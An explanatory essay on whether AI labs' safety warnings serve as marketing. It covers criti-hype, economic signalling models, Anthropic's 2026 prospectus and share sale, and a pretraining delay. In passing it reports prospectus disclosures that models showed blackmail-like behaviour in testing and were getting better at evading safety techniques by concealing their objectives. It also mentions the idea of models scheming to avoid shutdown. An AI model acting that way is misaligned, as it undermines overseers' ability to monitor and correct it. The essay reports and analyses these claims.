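# Are AI companies' safety warnings a form of marketing? Motives, effects and the cry-wolf problem

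## What critics mean when they call AI safety warnings marketing

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable AI models. Their executives and researchers often warn in public that the technology they are building could do enormous harm. The warnings cover lost jobs, cyberattacks and existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Few industries talk about their own products this way, and many critics have concluded that the warnings are a form of marketing.

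The accusation is older than ChatGPT. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023), a catalogue of objections to worrying about AI, includes the claim that people raise the alarm to win a technological race or to increase sales. People who made this claim mostly had Elon Musk in mind. The accusation gained prominence once chatbots became popular, and again in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

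### What the companies say and do

Safety messaging means the public statements and actions by which an AI company draws attention to the dangers of AI, including its own. The bluntest statements warn of human extinction. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a one-sentence declaration from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. *Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026), a study of the hype around ChatGPT, quotes its central claim that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Employees make such statements too. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), backed Coxon in a post reproduced in Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," Hubinger wrote, putting the chance above 10%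 within the next decade.

Companies also hold models back and give danger as the reason, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019 and Anthropic did with Claude Mythos in 2026. And they publish alarming test results, usually in a system card, a document that describes a model's training, failures and safety problems. System cards resemble the side-effect warnings in a drug advertisement, but they are voluntary, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) points out. The same article faults OpenAI's GPT-4 card for telling a much-repeated story about the model without mentioning the humans' prompts and interventions.

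Executives also issue warnings in essays. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the 19,000-word "The Adolescence of Technology" in January 2026. Futurism's *In Excelsis AI* quotes his description of it as a "possibly futile" attempt "to jolt people awake". The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* lists the dangers it covers: rogue AI systems, weapons of mass destruction, authoritarian control, economic disruption and extreme concentration of wealth. Such essays tend to overlap with another kind of safety messaging, the call for regulation. Amodei has argued for transparency laws, among other measures.

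A chief executive can sign a one-sentence warning in a minute, while a company that holds back a finished model gives up sales. It is also not always obvious who is speaking for the industry. Coxon was leaving Anthropic when he issued his warning. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the best-known call for a halt, a March 2023 open letter asking labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its signatories included academics. Critics often treat both Coxon's warning and the letter as corporate messaging, which makes their case look somewhat stronger than it is.

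### Criti-hype, from outside critics to the companies themselves

Critics who make this argument often use the term "criti-hype", which Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined in his 2021 essay "You're Doing It Wrong". It means criticism that accepts and spreads inflated claims about a technology's power. Vinsel described the method as "taking press releases from startups and covering them with hellscapes", a phrase the writer Cory Doctorow quotes in Pluralistic's *The real AI fight*.

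Vinsel's complaint was about critics, and the early examples concerned social media. Tristan Harris, a campaigner who appears in the documentary *The Social Dilemma*, said that designers' decisions would cause two billion people to have thoughts they did not intend to have. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* recounts Vinsel's objection that Harris had no evidence that designers could do this. If they could, advertisers would have good reason to pay for it, so Harris was in effect vouching for Facebook's product while attacking it. Doctorow made a similar complaint about Barack Obama in Pluralistic's *Don't believe Obama's Big Tech criti-hype*, after Obama blamed "the algorithm" for the rise of conspiratorial thinking.

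Criti-hype can also lead lawmakers to regulate the wrong thing. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on AI regulation in the United States, uses emotion recognition as an example. Senator Jeff Merkley worried that such systems would let governments pick out dissidents in public with great accuracy. A rule that addressed only that fear would do little for a job applicant whom such a system had misjudged.

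By 2023 writers were applying the idea to AI safety. Doctorow complained that critics of AI began by accepting what he called a "self-serving marketing claim" from the AI safety camp, that its software was close to self-awareness and therefore a good investment. In 2026 the meaning shifted further, to companies' criticism of themselves. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), an article for the campaign group Pull the Plug, defines criti-hype as "the use of hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech".

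The critics Vinsel described were dupes, so their motives were not in question. A company that criticises itself stands to gain, so applying the word "criti-hype" to companies raises the question of motive. The word also still implies, as it did in its first use, that the claims are inflated. Anyone who calls an extinction warning criti-hype is therefore assuming that the warning overstates what AI can do, and that assumption needs its own argument.

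### Four versions of the charge

Critics most often mean that the warnings advertise how capable the technology is. Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues roughly that AI companies can justify the extraordinary sums they need from investors only if their product is extraordinarily powerful, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end the species. He points to the trillion-dollar stock market listings that OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering. "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails," he writes in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). Thomas Germain made a similar case for the BBC in April 2026 in "Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them". The linguist Emily Bender told the BBC that the warnings were "part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power",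 according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

Serazio's own research fits the claim that "doom sells" a little awkwardly. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI, and the themes he reports include entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. The commercials he describes offer help with a book club or a child's fan letter. If dread sold chatbots to households, some of it would probably appear in the companies' paid advertising. Perhaps the frightening pitch is aimed only at investors, but that is a narrower claim.

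Other writers find the pitch absurd. In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, Smith (2026) imagines a salesman for a microwave that cooks perfectly but paralyses the whole family and might kill them. Newport, who calls the practice "doom trolling", asks readers in *Dear AI Companies* to imagine Ford announcing that its pickup trucks may burst into flames and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. Neither comparison fully answers Serazio's argument. Catching fire doesn't make a truck better at hauling, but according to the companies, the abilities that would make an AI system dangerous are largely the ones that would make it useful.

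Another complaint is that the warnings distract from harms AI is already doing. Richard Seymour argues this in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), and Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a group that reports on automated decision-making in Europe, gives the history in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026). When scientists linked cigarettes to disease in the 1950s, tobacco companies asked for more research, and other industries copied them. Kayser-Bril writes that AI companies do the reverse and flood the debate with future dangers. He points to official American and European documents on AI risk, from 2016 and 2021, that never mention societal collapse. In early 2023 politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information, but by September Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission,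 was repeating the extinction statement in a speech.

That sequence shows that the agenda gained an item. Researchers have since questioned members of the public to find out whether the older items lost attention as a result. Kayser-Bril's evidence of intent is even weaker. He notes that none of the executives who backed the pause of March 2023 then paused, and that Musk had earlier promoted the hyperloop, a transport system that existed only in theory, to stop a high-speed railway in California. He thinks a secret plan is unlikely, and that executives more probably saw how well the story worked and kept telling it.

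Bareis reaches a similar view more systematically. He examined chatbot companies' websites, statements by 17 prominent technology figures and coverage in *The New York Times* from November 2022 to August 2024, and concluded that apocalyptic talk had sidelined questions about who owns the models, data and infrastructure. His method suits the study of what people said, but he acknowledges that he did not measure investment. His 17 figures also include the scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, whose warnings are hard to explain as attempts to sell a chatbot.

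Warnings may also win companies favourable rules. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) describes two ways this can happen. Talk of extinction puts executives at the centre of the policy debate, where they can suggest to regulators that the danger is terrifying and that only the companies know how to deal with it. Such talk also lets a company call for regulation of a future superintelligence (a system that far outperforms people at almost everything) while its present products go unregulated. Kayser-Bril thinks something like this happened in Brussels, where von der Leyen praised voluntary rules and later pushed to weaken the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI.

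Some people who make this charge instead mean regulatory capture, in which rules are shaped to serve the firms they should restrain. Jones describes the suspicion that labs want legislation because it raises costs for their rivals. If Kayser-Bril is right, weak law should follow the labs' warnings, whereas capture should produce law strict enough to hurt somebody. A company might achieve both, with light duties for itself and heavy ones for smaller firms, but a weakened law is not by itself evidence of capture. Labs are also not the only firms that could benefit. *The Psychology of AI Doom*, an essay on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, observes that new compliance duties create business for firms that sell compliance, and alleges that a backer of a proposed California safety law had such a conflict of interest.

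The remaining version is about brand: a lab that warns about AI in general can present itself as the careful one. The New Republic reads Amodei's essay this way. It calls the message that "we are the responsible ones" both a moral claim and "a competitive moat", and notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion seventeen days after the essay came out. The timing alone proves little, since investors would normally have been discussing a deal of that size well before it closed. This argument differs from Serazio's because a reputation for care helps only the company that has it, whereas an Anthropic warning that persuades people AI is powerful also benefits OpenAI.

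The same reputation may attract staff. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who wrote the Techdirt article, asked in 2023 what could appeal more to future employees and investors than a machine that might become superintelligent. She offered no data, and the reputation also has a drawback, because people who join a lab out of fear of AI sometimes quit publicly. Andrew Doyle recalls two earlier cases in a commentary on Coxon's resignation. Jan Leike quit OpenAI in 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, saying that "the world is in peril".

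### Motive, effect and truth

The charge conflates three questions: what the speaker intends, what effect the warning has, and whether it is true. Critics who seem to be making the same accusation answer these questions quite differently.

| Critic | Does the speaker mean it? | What does the warning do? | Is it true? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serazio | Leaves it open | Helps to sell AI | The risks "can be real" |
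| Seymour, in Jacobin | Yes | Justifies investment, distracts from present damage | No |
| Kayser-Bril | Treats it as strategy | Makes current risks look small, softens law | Owes more to films than to facts |
| Jones | Sees self-promotion | Wins publicity, confuses the public | Exaggerated, though some serious risks are real |

Coxon had insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio replied that a warning can be both alarmist and an advertisement, "intentional or not", which is a claim about its effect and does not question Coxon's honesty. Seymour goes further and says he does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. He disputes the content of their warnings, arguing that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat and so cannot scheme to avoid being switched off. But he also accepts that describing a model as if it had goals "predicts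 well in a range of tested circumstances". If so, the description might also predict harmful behaviour, whether or not the model really has goals. Facts about Anthropic's fundraising would not settle this dispute, because it is about machines.

Both sides tend to underestimate how hard it is to judge motives. The New Republic judges Amodei's proposed remedies too modest for someone who "genuinely believes" that catastrophe may be a year or two away. It then says that a lab that wanted to stop could not, because staff would defect, investors would sue and China would carry on. In that case even a terrified chief executive might propose modest remedies, so the proposals reveal little about what Amodei believes. Defenders can overreach as well. *AI Risk Skepticism* dismisses the case against Musk because he gave $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before anyone accused him, but that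 is evidence only about Musk's own motives. Someone issuing warnings may also be neither sincere nor lying. Bareis, borrowing from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, thinks the people who drive hype mostly do not care whether their claims are true.

Whether a warning is true, whether the company means it and whether it increases sales are separate questions, as a bottle of drain cleaner shows. The manufacturer warns on the label that the liquid burns skin on contact. The warning is true, and the manufacturer means it because it does not want injured customers. A shopper with a blocked sink may also take the warning as a sign that the cleaner works, and buy it over a milder brand. The extra sale does not make the warning false, and the manufacturer's sincerity does not rule out an effect on sales.

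### The worry about crying wolf

Warnings that help sell a product today could still make people less likely to believe later ones. Jones makes this complaint most directly, writing that when a new "catastrophe" arrives, he cannot tell whether it is real or "whether an IPO lurks around the corner". Doyle finds many of the AI warnings credible, but fears that people will instinctively dismiss them after hearing failed prophecies about the climate, such as one ecologist's forecast that no humans would be left on Earth by 2026. The press also shows hints of weariness. Forlini (2026) began her article on Coxon, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, with the words "Another day, another doomsday AI post".

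The cry-wolf effect occurs when false alarms make people less likely to believe or respond to later warnings. It does not depend on motive, because an honest forecaster who is often wrong might lose an audience just as a liar would. A lab may gain publicity from its warning, but people who stop listening may ignore the next one, even if it comes from someone else.

Whether any of this has happened depends partly on what counts as a false alarm, meaning a warning after which the harm does not occur within the stated time. Jones's list of failures is loose on this point because it mixes warnings about AI with optimistic predictions, such as Bill Gates's in 2004 that spam would disappear within two years. Coxon spoke of the end of the decade, so it is too early to judge that warning. Hubinger's figure is harder to judge. He puts the chance of extinction during the decade at a little above 10%,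 so he expects it not to happen. An uneventful decade would not show that he was wrong, although many listeners would probably remember his warning as a false alarm.

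## How a warning can advertise a product, and how investors reacted

Advertising matters most when buyers cannot inspect what they are buying. Investors in a frontier lab are in roughly that position, since much of what they pay for is models the lab has not built yet. They have to guess how good those models will be from what the lab says and does, including its warnings.

### Why danger can sound like quality

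Serazio describes the simplest way a warning can help sell a model, which is that calling the model dangerous implies it is capable. A model that could help someone make a nerve agent must contain a lot of knowledge about chemistry, and a drug company might pay to use it.

Only some dangers advertise a product, though. Before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it published a prospectus, which describes a company's finances and risks to prospective investors. According to extracts in DMNews's *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that someone trying to make a chemical or biological weapon could get "meaningful assistance" from its most capable models, and that its models had shown "behavior resembling blackmail" in testing. Knowledge of chemistry is a useful ability that someone could misuse, but a tendency to blackmail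 is closer to a defect, at least for a business deciding whether to let the model read its email. Critics who say that doom sells should probably specify which dangers they mean.

A warning can also make a company's other claims more believable, because people tend to trust a statement that seems to hurt whoever makes it. American courts admit some second-hand evidence on that basis. Customers may likewise believe a car dealer about the engine if he points out a scratch on the door. But this works only while listeners think the admission hurts the speaker. Someone who agrees with Serazio that warnings help to sell AI has no reason to treat them as admissions, so warnings would be less effective as marketing if everyone believed they helped to sell AI.

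Limiting access to a product may also suggest that it is valuable. Buyers often take a waiting list as a sign of quality, and a lab sends a similar signal when it keeps a model from the general public on safety grounds. But outsiders usually can't see what the lab is holding back.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists have worked out fairly precisely when a listener should believe someone who has a stake in the answer. They start from cheap talk, a statement the speaker loses nothing by making and so could make whether or not it is true. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel built the standard model of cheap talk in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982).

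In a version with an AI lab, the lab knows how capable its new model is, on a scale from 0 to 1, but an investor knows only that every value is equally likely. The lab sends a free message, and the investor then estimates the model's capability. The investor wants the estimate to be right, while the lab wants it to be too high by some amount, b.

If b is zero, the lab can tell the truth. If b is 0.1, the investor can't trust exact figures, because the lab would always inflate them, but a rough message can still be informative. Suppose the lab says "modest" when the model is below 0.3 and "alarming" when it is above. An investor who hears "modest" guesses 0.15, the middle of that range, and one who hears "alarming" guesses 0.65. A lab whose model is exactly at 0.3 would like the investor to guess 0.4, which is equally far from both guesses, so it doesn't care which word it uses. Labs below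 0.3 do better with "modest" and labs above it do better with "alarming", so no lab has a reason to lie.

In general, the dividing line is at 0.5 − 2b, where b measures the lab's wish to exaggerate. As b grows, the line moves down and fewer labs admit to being modest. When b reaches 0.25, the line reaches zero, so every lab sends the same message and the investor learns nothing from it.

A lab that is about to sell shares presumably wants investors to think as highly of its models as possible, which puts it well past that point. So in this model, a warning shouldn't raise anyone's opinion of such a lab's technology if the lab risks nothing by issuing it. A warning can be informative only if something restrains the lab from exaggerating, such as buyers who test the product or a risk of being sued. In practice, Anthropic's warnings do carry a little legal risk. The company told investors that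 its own public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*).

Actions can be more convincing than words if they are harder for people whose claims are false. Michael Spence showed this in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), using education. Suppose that some workers produce 2 units of value and others produce 1, that employers can't tell them apart, and that schooling teaches nothing useful. A year of schooling takes 1 unit of effort for the less productive workers and half a unit for the more productive ones. Employers offer a wage of 2 to anyone with eighteen months of schooling and a wage of 1 to everyone else. The more productive workers gain 1 unit of pay for 0.75 units of effort, so they go to school. The others would have to spend 1.5 units of effort to gain 1 unit of pay, so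 they don't. Employers can then tell the two groups apart by their schooling. They couldn't if schooling took both groups the same effort, however much that was.

Applied to AI, this reasoning somewhat weakens the idea that holding a model back advertises its power. A credible signal of capability should cost less for labs with better models, but a lab gives up far more revenue by withholding a brilliant model than a mediocre one. An investor should therefore discount the announcement unless outsiders have tested the model. A long delay might still show that the lab has money in the bank, since a struggling lab can't afford to wait as long as one with plenty of revenue from existing products.

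### A buyer's arithmetic

How much a warning impresses a buyer depends on which other labs issue warnings. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 30% chance that a certain lab has made a breakthrough. The buyer believes that labs with a breakthrough issue warnings 80% of the time, and that labs without one do so 40% of the time.

In a hypothetical group of 100 such labs, 30 have made a breakthrough, and 24 of those give a warning. The other 70 have not, but 28 of them give a warning anyway. So 52 labs give warnings, and 24 of those, or 46%, have made a breakthrough. Hearing the warning therefore raises the buyer's estimate that a lab has made a breakthrough from 30% to 46%.

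Labs without a breakthrough can see this too, and warnings are easy to issue. Suppose these labs also start warning 80% of the time. Then 56 of them give warnings alongside the same 24 capable labs, so 30% of the labs that warn (24 out of 80) are capable. That is the same share as among all the labs, so the buyer learns nothing from a warning.

| How often labs without a breakthrough give warnings | Buyer's estimate after a warning | Buyer's estimate after silence |
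| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 46% | 12.5% |
| 60% | 36% | 18% |
| 80% | 30% | 30% |

The right-hand column shows why rivals would copy the warnings. When warnings are informative, silence is too, so a lab that says nothing has its rating fall from 30% to 12.5%. It can avoid this by issuing warnings as well, but each lab that does so makes them less useful as advertising.

The arithmetic also counts against the broadest version of the charge, that warnings raise the value of the whole industry. In the top row, 52 labs end up at 46% and 48 at 12.5%, so the average is still 30%. A buyer who knows how often labs give warnings will think better of some labs after hearing them and worse of others, but no better of labs in general. The industry as a whole could gain only if investors were somewhat naive or the warnings introduced a possibility they hadn't considered. The second condition may have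 been true in early 2023, when powerful AI was a new idea to most investors, but that is harder to believe of 2026.

Amodei has described something close to this copying by rivals as Anthropic's goal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, he wrote that the company wanted "to make safety something on which AI companies compete", which he calls a race to the top. He explained the mechanism two months later in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few of these conversations, he says, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

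A critic could fairly quote this as an admission that Anthropic's caution brings it commercial advantages. But Amodei is also encouraging his rivals to remove those advantages by adopting the same practices, which advertisers don't usually do. These practices are harder to copy than warnings. Any company can publish a frightening essay, but to match Anthropic's use of outside evaluators, a rival would have to give outsiders access much like an employee's. If Spence is right, practices should keep their value as advertising for longer than warnings do.

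### What the prospectus said about risk

Anthropic's share sale is the best-documented case of a frontier lab describing its dangers directly to potential investors. The company filed its prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026. According to Ortutay's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026), 93 of the filing's 335 pages covered "risk factors", the things that could hurt shareholders' investments. Chakravorti puts the risk section at 69,800 words, about 30% of the total. SpaceX, which competes with Anthropic in AI, had used 38 of more than 250 pages to describe its risks.

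In the sentence that attracted the most attention, Anthropic reported concerns, "both within our organization" and outside it, that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers did not take enough care. As DMNews points out, this statement is conditional. Amodei had already signed the extinction statement in 2023, so investors who had been following the company probably learned little from it.

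The 93 pages of risks in Anthropic's IPO filing are weak evidence of marketing, because American securities law requires any company that sells shares to the public to disclose what could go wrong. Shareholders can sue over a serious risk that the company left out, but they rarely have grounds to sue because it listed too many. The company's lawyers therefore have good reason to add risks and little reason to cut them, whatever the executives believe. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (2026) that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. This is the case in the bottom row of the table above, where everyone has to give warnings and readers can therefore learn little about a company from the fact that it gave one.

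The legal duty doesn't fully explain the gap between Anthropic and SpaceX, because the same law applied to both. Part of the reason may be that Anthropic had little choice after its earlier statements. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. A company whose chief executive has said that in public would be taking a legal risk if it left the subject out of its prospectus. Anthropic also had some unusual risks to describe. It told investors that its models were getting better at evading some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment might decline as a result. It also said that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. In addition, it was fighting the Pentagon in court. Anthropic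 may still have wanted to impress investors, but the length of the section is poor evidence that it did.

The choice of dangers might be a better clue than the number of pages. Chakravorti compared the prospectus with a register of 103 AI risks he compiled with the charity Oxfam. He found that Anthropic mentioned overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentioned deskilling, the loss of ability in people who let AI do their work. Neither harm makes a model sound impressive, so a company that picked dangers for their advertising value might well leave them out. But a company might also leave them out if it used the risk section for its intended purpose and listed only things likely to cost its shareholders money.

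The founders' letter to prospective shareholders, in the same filing, is a better place to look for a sales pitch. The founders called Anthropic "a deeply values-driven organization" and wrote that something as powerful as AI "can be used for ill as well as good". The law did not require this wording. Ortutay thinks the size of the risk, together with the size of the potential benefit, is in some ways the company's main selling point.

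Anthropic could also make claims about capability without mentioning danger. Max Tegmark, a campaigner for AI safety, accuses its leaders of warning the public that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, could end in human extinction, while telling prospective investors that it is a "competitive advantage". If he is right, the contrast is embarrassing, but it also weakens the theory that the warnings are a sales pitch. A company that can tell investors directly that its AI is speeding up its research has less need to hint at it by frightening them.

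### The share sale

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion. Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) describes this as the largest initial public offering on record. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, which was 17% above the offer price but 13% below the opening price.

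The sale shows that a prospectus naming existential risk did not scare investors away, but not whether the warning attracted them, because nobody knows how much the same company would have raised with a less dramatic risk section. Investors were also buying a stake in a fast-growing business and a widely discussed technology. The first day's rise in the share price is weak evidence too. Underwriters, the banks that organise a share sale, typically set the price below what they expect the shares to trade at, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026).

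That article was about the following Tuesday, 24 November, when the shares fell 13% to below $76. The cause was not immediately clear. By then the warnings in the prospectus had been public for four weeks, so investors had had plenty of time to take into account any advertising value in them.

### The delay of 30 November

Six days later, on Monday 30 November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announcing that Anthropic had delayed its next model for safety reasons. The shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened, and Fortune reported in its headline that they had jumped "on the news". This seemed to be a cleaner test of how investors react, and it looked like a good example to critics who think that caution is a sales technique.

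News reports differed about what Anthropic had delayed. Fortune's story, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), is mostly about training, although its headline refers to a release. CNN's story, Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026), is about releases. StanislavKrym's post on the forum LessWrong, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), includes the relevant passage of the essay. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of text, so the delay applied to a model that did not exist yet.

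Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. This delayed some launches, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Both kinds of report were right because they were about different models.

The difference affects how to interpret the share price, because a model that starts pretraining in January instead of November would not have earned anything for months in either case. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that the existing models stayed on sale. Investors may have concluded that the delay would lose Anthropic little money. Archimedes, a LessWrong commenter, suggested that it might set Anthropic back very little if the company had just finished pretraining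 one set of models and planned to spend the next few weeks on later stages anyway. Amodei, however, called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

#### Other reasons for the rise

The most obvious alternative explanation for the rise in the shares is a rumour that Anthropic had found a way to break RSA-2048, a form of encryption that protects much of the internet. People in the industry had been speculating about this over the preceding weekend, and on Monday Reuters reported that the company was planning an announcement about encryption. *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It's Discovered Something Earth-Shaking* (Tangermann, 2026) attributed most of the rise to the rumour and did not mention the delay.

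The timing gives the rumour some support. The German financial site finanzen.net published *Anthropic-Aktie im Aufwind* (2026), or "Anthropic shares on the rise", at 6:13 that morning, New York time. The article was about a cryptic post by an Anthropic security engineer and the resulting speculation about Bitcoin, which relies on cryptography. The first version of the Axios report on the essay, Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026), dates from 9:07, 23 minutes before the market opened. The German headline may refer to the previous Friday, when the shares gained 10.98%, but in that case the rally also began before the essay.

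EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) reports that shares in companies tied to cryptocurrency fell by between about 2% and 3% that day, while the Nasdaq index rose 1.45%. This is consistent with some traders worrying about encryption, although small falls like these are common. Anthropic's shares kept climbing after the opening and finished 15.86% up. Investors usually react to public news quickly, and the essay was already public when trading began, so something else probably accounts for a good part of the rise later in the day.

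What happened after the rumour was cleared up fits this explanation less well. On Monday evening Anthropic published papers on possible weaknesses in post-quantum encryption, the newer standards meant to withstand future quantum computers. This was much less serious than breaking RSA. If investors had bought the shares only because of the rumour, the price should have dropped once they knew the truth, but it was holding up on Tuesday morning, as Tangermann reported in *Anthropic Just Released the Results That Had the Cybersecurity World Sweating Bullets* (2026).

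Tangermann suggests that investors bought because a rumour led them to think Anthropic might have a model that "could bring the web to its knees". If he is right, they inferred capability from danger, as critics describe, although the company had not issued a warning. The episode would then be decent evidence that danger can impress investors, but it would not be evidence that the delay impressed them.

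The essay contained a good deal of other news. Amodei said that no security incident lay behind the delay, which may have reassured people who had read rumours over the weekend. He reported that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. More than 100 technical staff, including some of the most senior people working on capabilities, were moving to safety and security work. The company would not use any model that advances the frontier for research aimed at improving later models until 14 days after training it. He also proposed a federal law that would slow down Anthropic's competitors as well as Anthropic. Investors might have liked or disliked any of these announcements, which all came out at the same time.

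Finally, the shares may just have been recovering from an earlier slump, which Tangermann links partly to the scandal around Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. That scandal had nothing to do with Anthropic's warnings. Some other technology companies also did well on Monday, including the data storage makers Seagate and Western Digital, which each rose by more than 10%.

#### What an event study would need

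Economists measure the effect of news on a share price with an event study. They look at several months of prices from before the news and estimate how the share normally moves with the market. From this they calculate the return they would have expected on the day, and subtract it from the actual one:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual daily drift and β is how strongly it responds to the market. If α is zero and β is 1, Anthropic's abnormal return on 30 November was 15.86 − 1.45, or about 14.4 percentage points. If β is 3, which would be an unusually strong response, the abnormal return is still about 11.5 points. The market's rise therefore can't explain most of the share's gain.

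The next step is to ask whether a move of that size is unusual for the share, but Anthropic had been listed for only six trading days. That gives five daily changes in the closing price, far too few to estimate β or the size of a normal daily move. On two of the four trading days before the announcement, the price had moved by more than 10%, once in each direction. By that standard, a 7% rise at the opening is not unusual.

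A proper study would also need minute-by-minute prices and the exact times of the essay, the Reuters report and the main rumours. It would have to allow for what investors already expected, because share prices respond only to surprises. Amodei had called for a slower pace in September, and at the opening bell on 19 November he had promised to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems". If investors had feared a six-month delay, a six-week delay would have been good news.

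The best study would, above all, examine many safety announcements by listed companies instead of just one. It would exclude announcements that came with other news and also track competitors' share prices. If warnings advertise AI in general, a warning from Anthropic should also raise the share price of Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. If they advertise Anthropic's brand, only Anthropic's share price should rise. If investors think a delay gives up part of a company's lead, Alphabet's share price should rise and Anthropic's should fall.

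Even a clear positive result would not prove that investors were impressed by how dangerous the next model sounded. They could be rewarding the delay because it made a serious safety incident less likely. Anthropic had told investors in its prospectus that such an incident could damage its reputation and bring on sweeping regulation, so a delay that reduces the risk makes the company more valuable.

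### Evidence from customers

Customers, unlike investors, can often try the product. Suppose the buyer in the earlier example, who starts at 30%, runs a trial that 90% of breakthrough models pass and only 10% of others do. A pass raises the buyer's estimate that the model is a breakthrough to 79% without a warning and 88% with one. The warning adds 16 percentage points before the trial but only 9 after a pass, and a better trial would reduce its effect further. Anthropic gets a large share of its revenue from a few customers, including Microsoft and SpaceX, which are well able to run their own tests. Such customers are unlikely to learn much more from a frightening essay.

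A warning may also put a buyer off. Suppose a model would be worth $1 million to a business if it were a breakthrough, and nothing otherwise. If the business sees a 30% chance of a breakthrough, it should be willing to pay up to $300,000. If a warning raises that estimate to 46%, the limit rises to about $460,000. But if the warning also leads the business's lawyers to expect an extra $200,000 in safety reviews and insurance, the limit drops to about $260,000, which is $40,000 less than before the warning.

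Most of what is known about real customers comes from the seller. Ortutay reports that Anthropic courts business customers by emphasising its concern for safety, which suggests that its sales staff think this works. Amodei says that the company has many times given up revenue, or part of its commercial lead, for its mission. Anthropic also told investors that its dispute with the Pentagon, which began when the company refused to allow certain military and surveillance uses, might lead customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere. These statements suggest that a reputation for caution can both win and lose business, but they don't measure what buyers did, so they can't show which effect is larger.

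They also concern caution more than alarm. A bank might choose Anthropic because its models are less likely to leak confidential data, without caring whether they could end civilisation. To separate the effect of alarm from that of caution, a researcher could show purchasing managers the same description of a model, add a warning about catastrophic risk to half the copies, and ask what they would pay. Sales figures would be harder to interpret, because labs often publish their most alarming findings on the day they launch a better model, and a better model would raise sales even if nobody read the warning.

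## Whether warnings win companies favourable regulation

Critics suspect that frontier labs warn of catastrophe partly to persuade lawmakers to pass laws that their competitors must obey. This suspicion is easier to check than most claims about motive, because it predicts which rules a lab will support and whom those rules will burden.

### How alarm could turn into an advantage

Alarm does seem to create demand for rules, which is the first step in the argument. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes "a remarkable shift" in the American debate after Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's hacking abilities in April 2026. The change was clearest among Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing worries about AI and national security. But Anthropic had announced a new ability along with the danger, so a warning alone might have had less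 effect.

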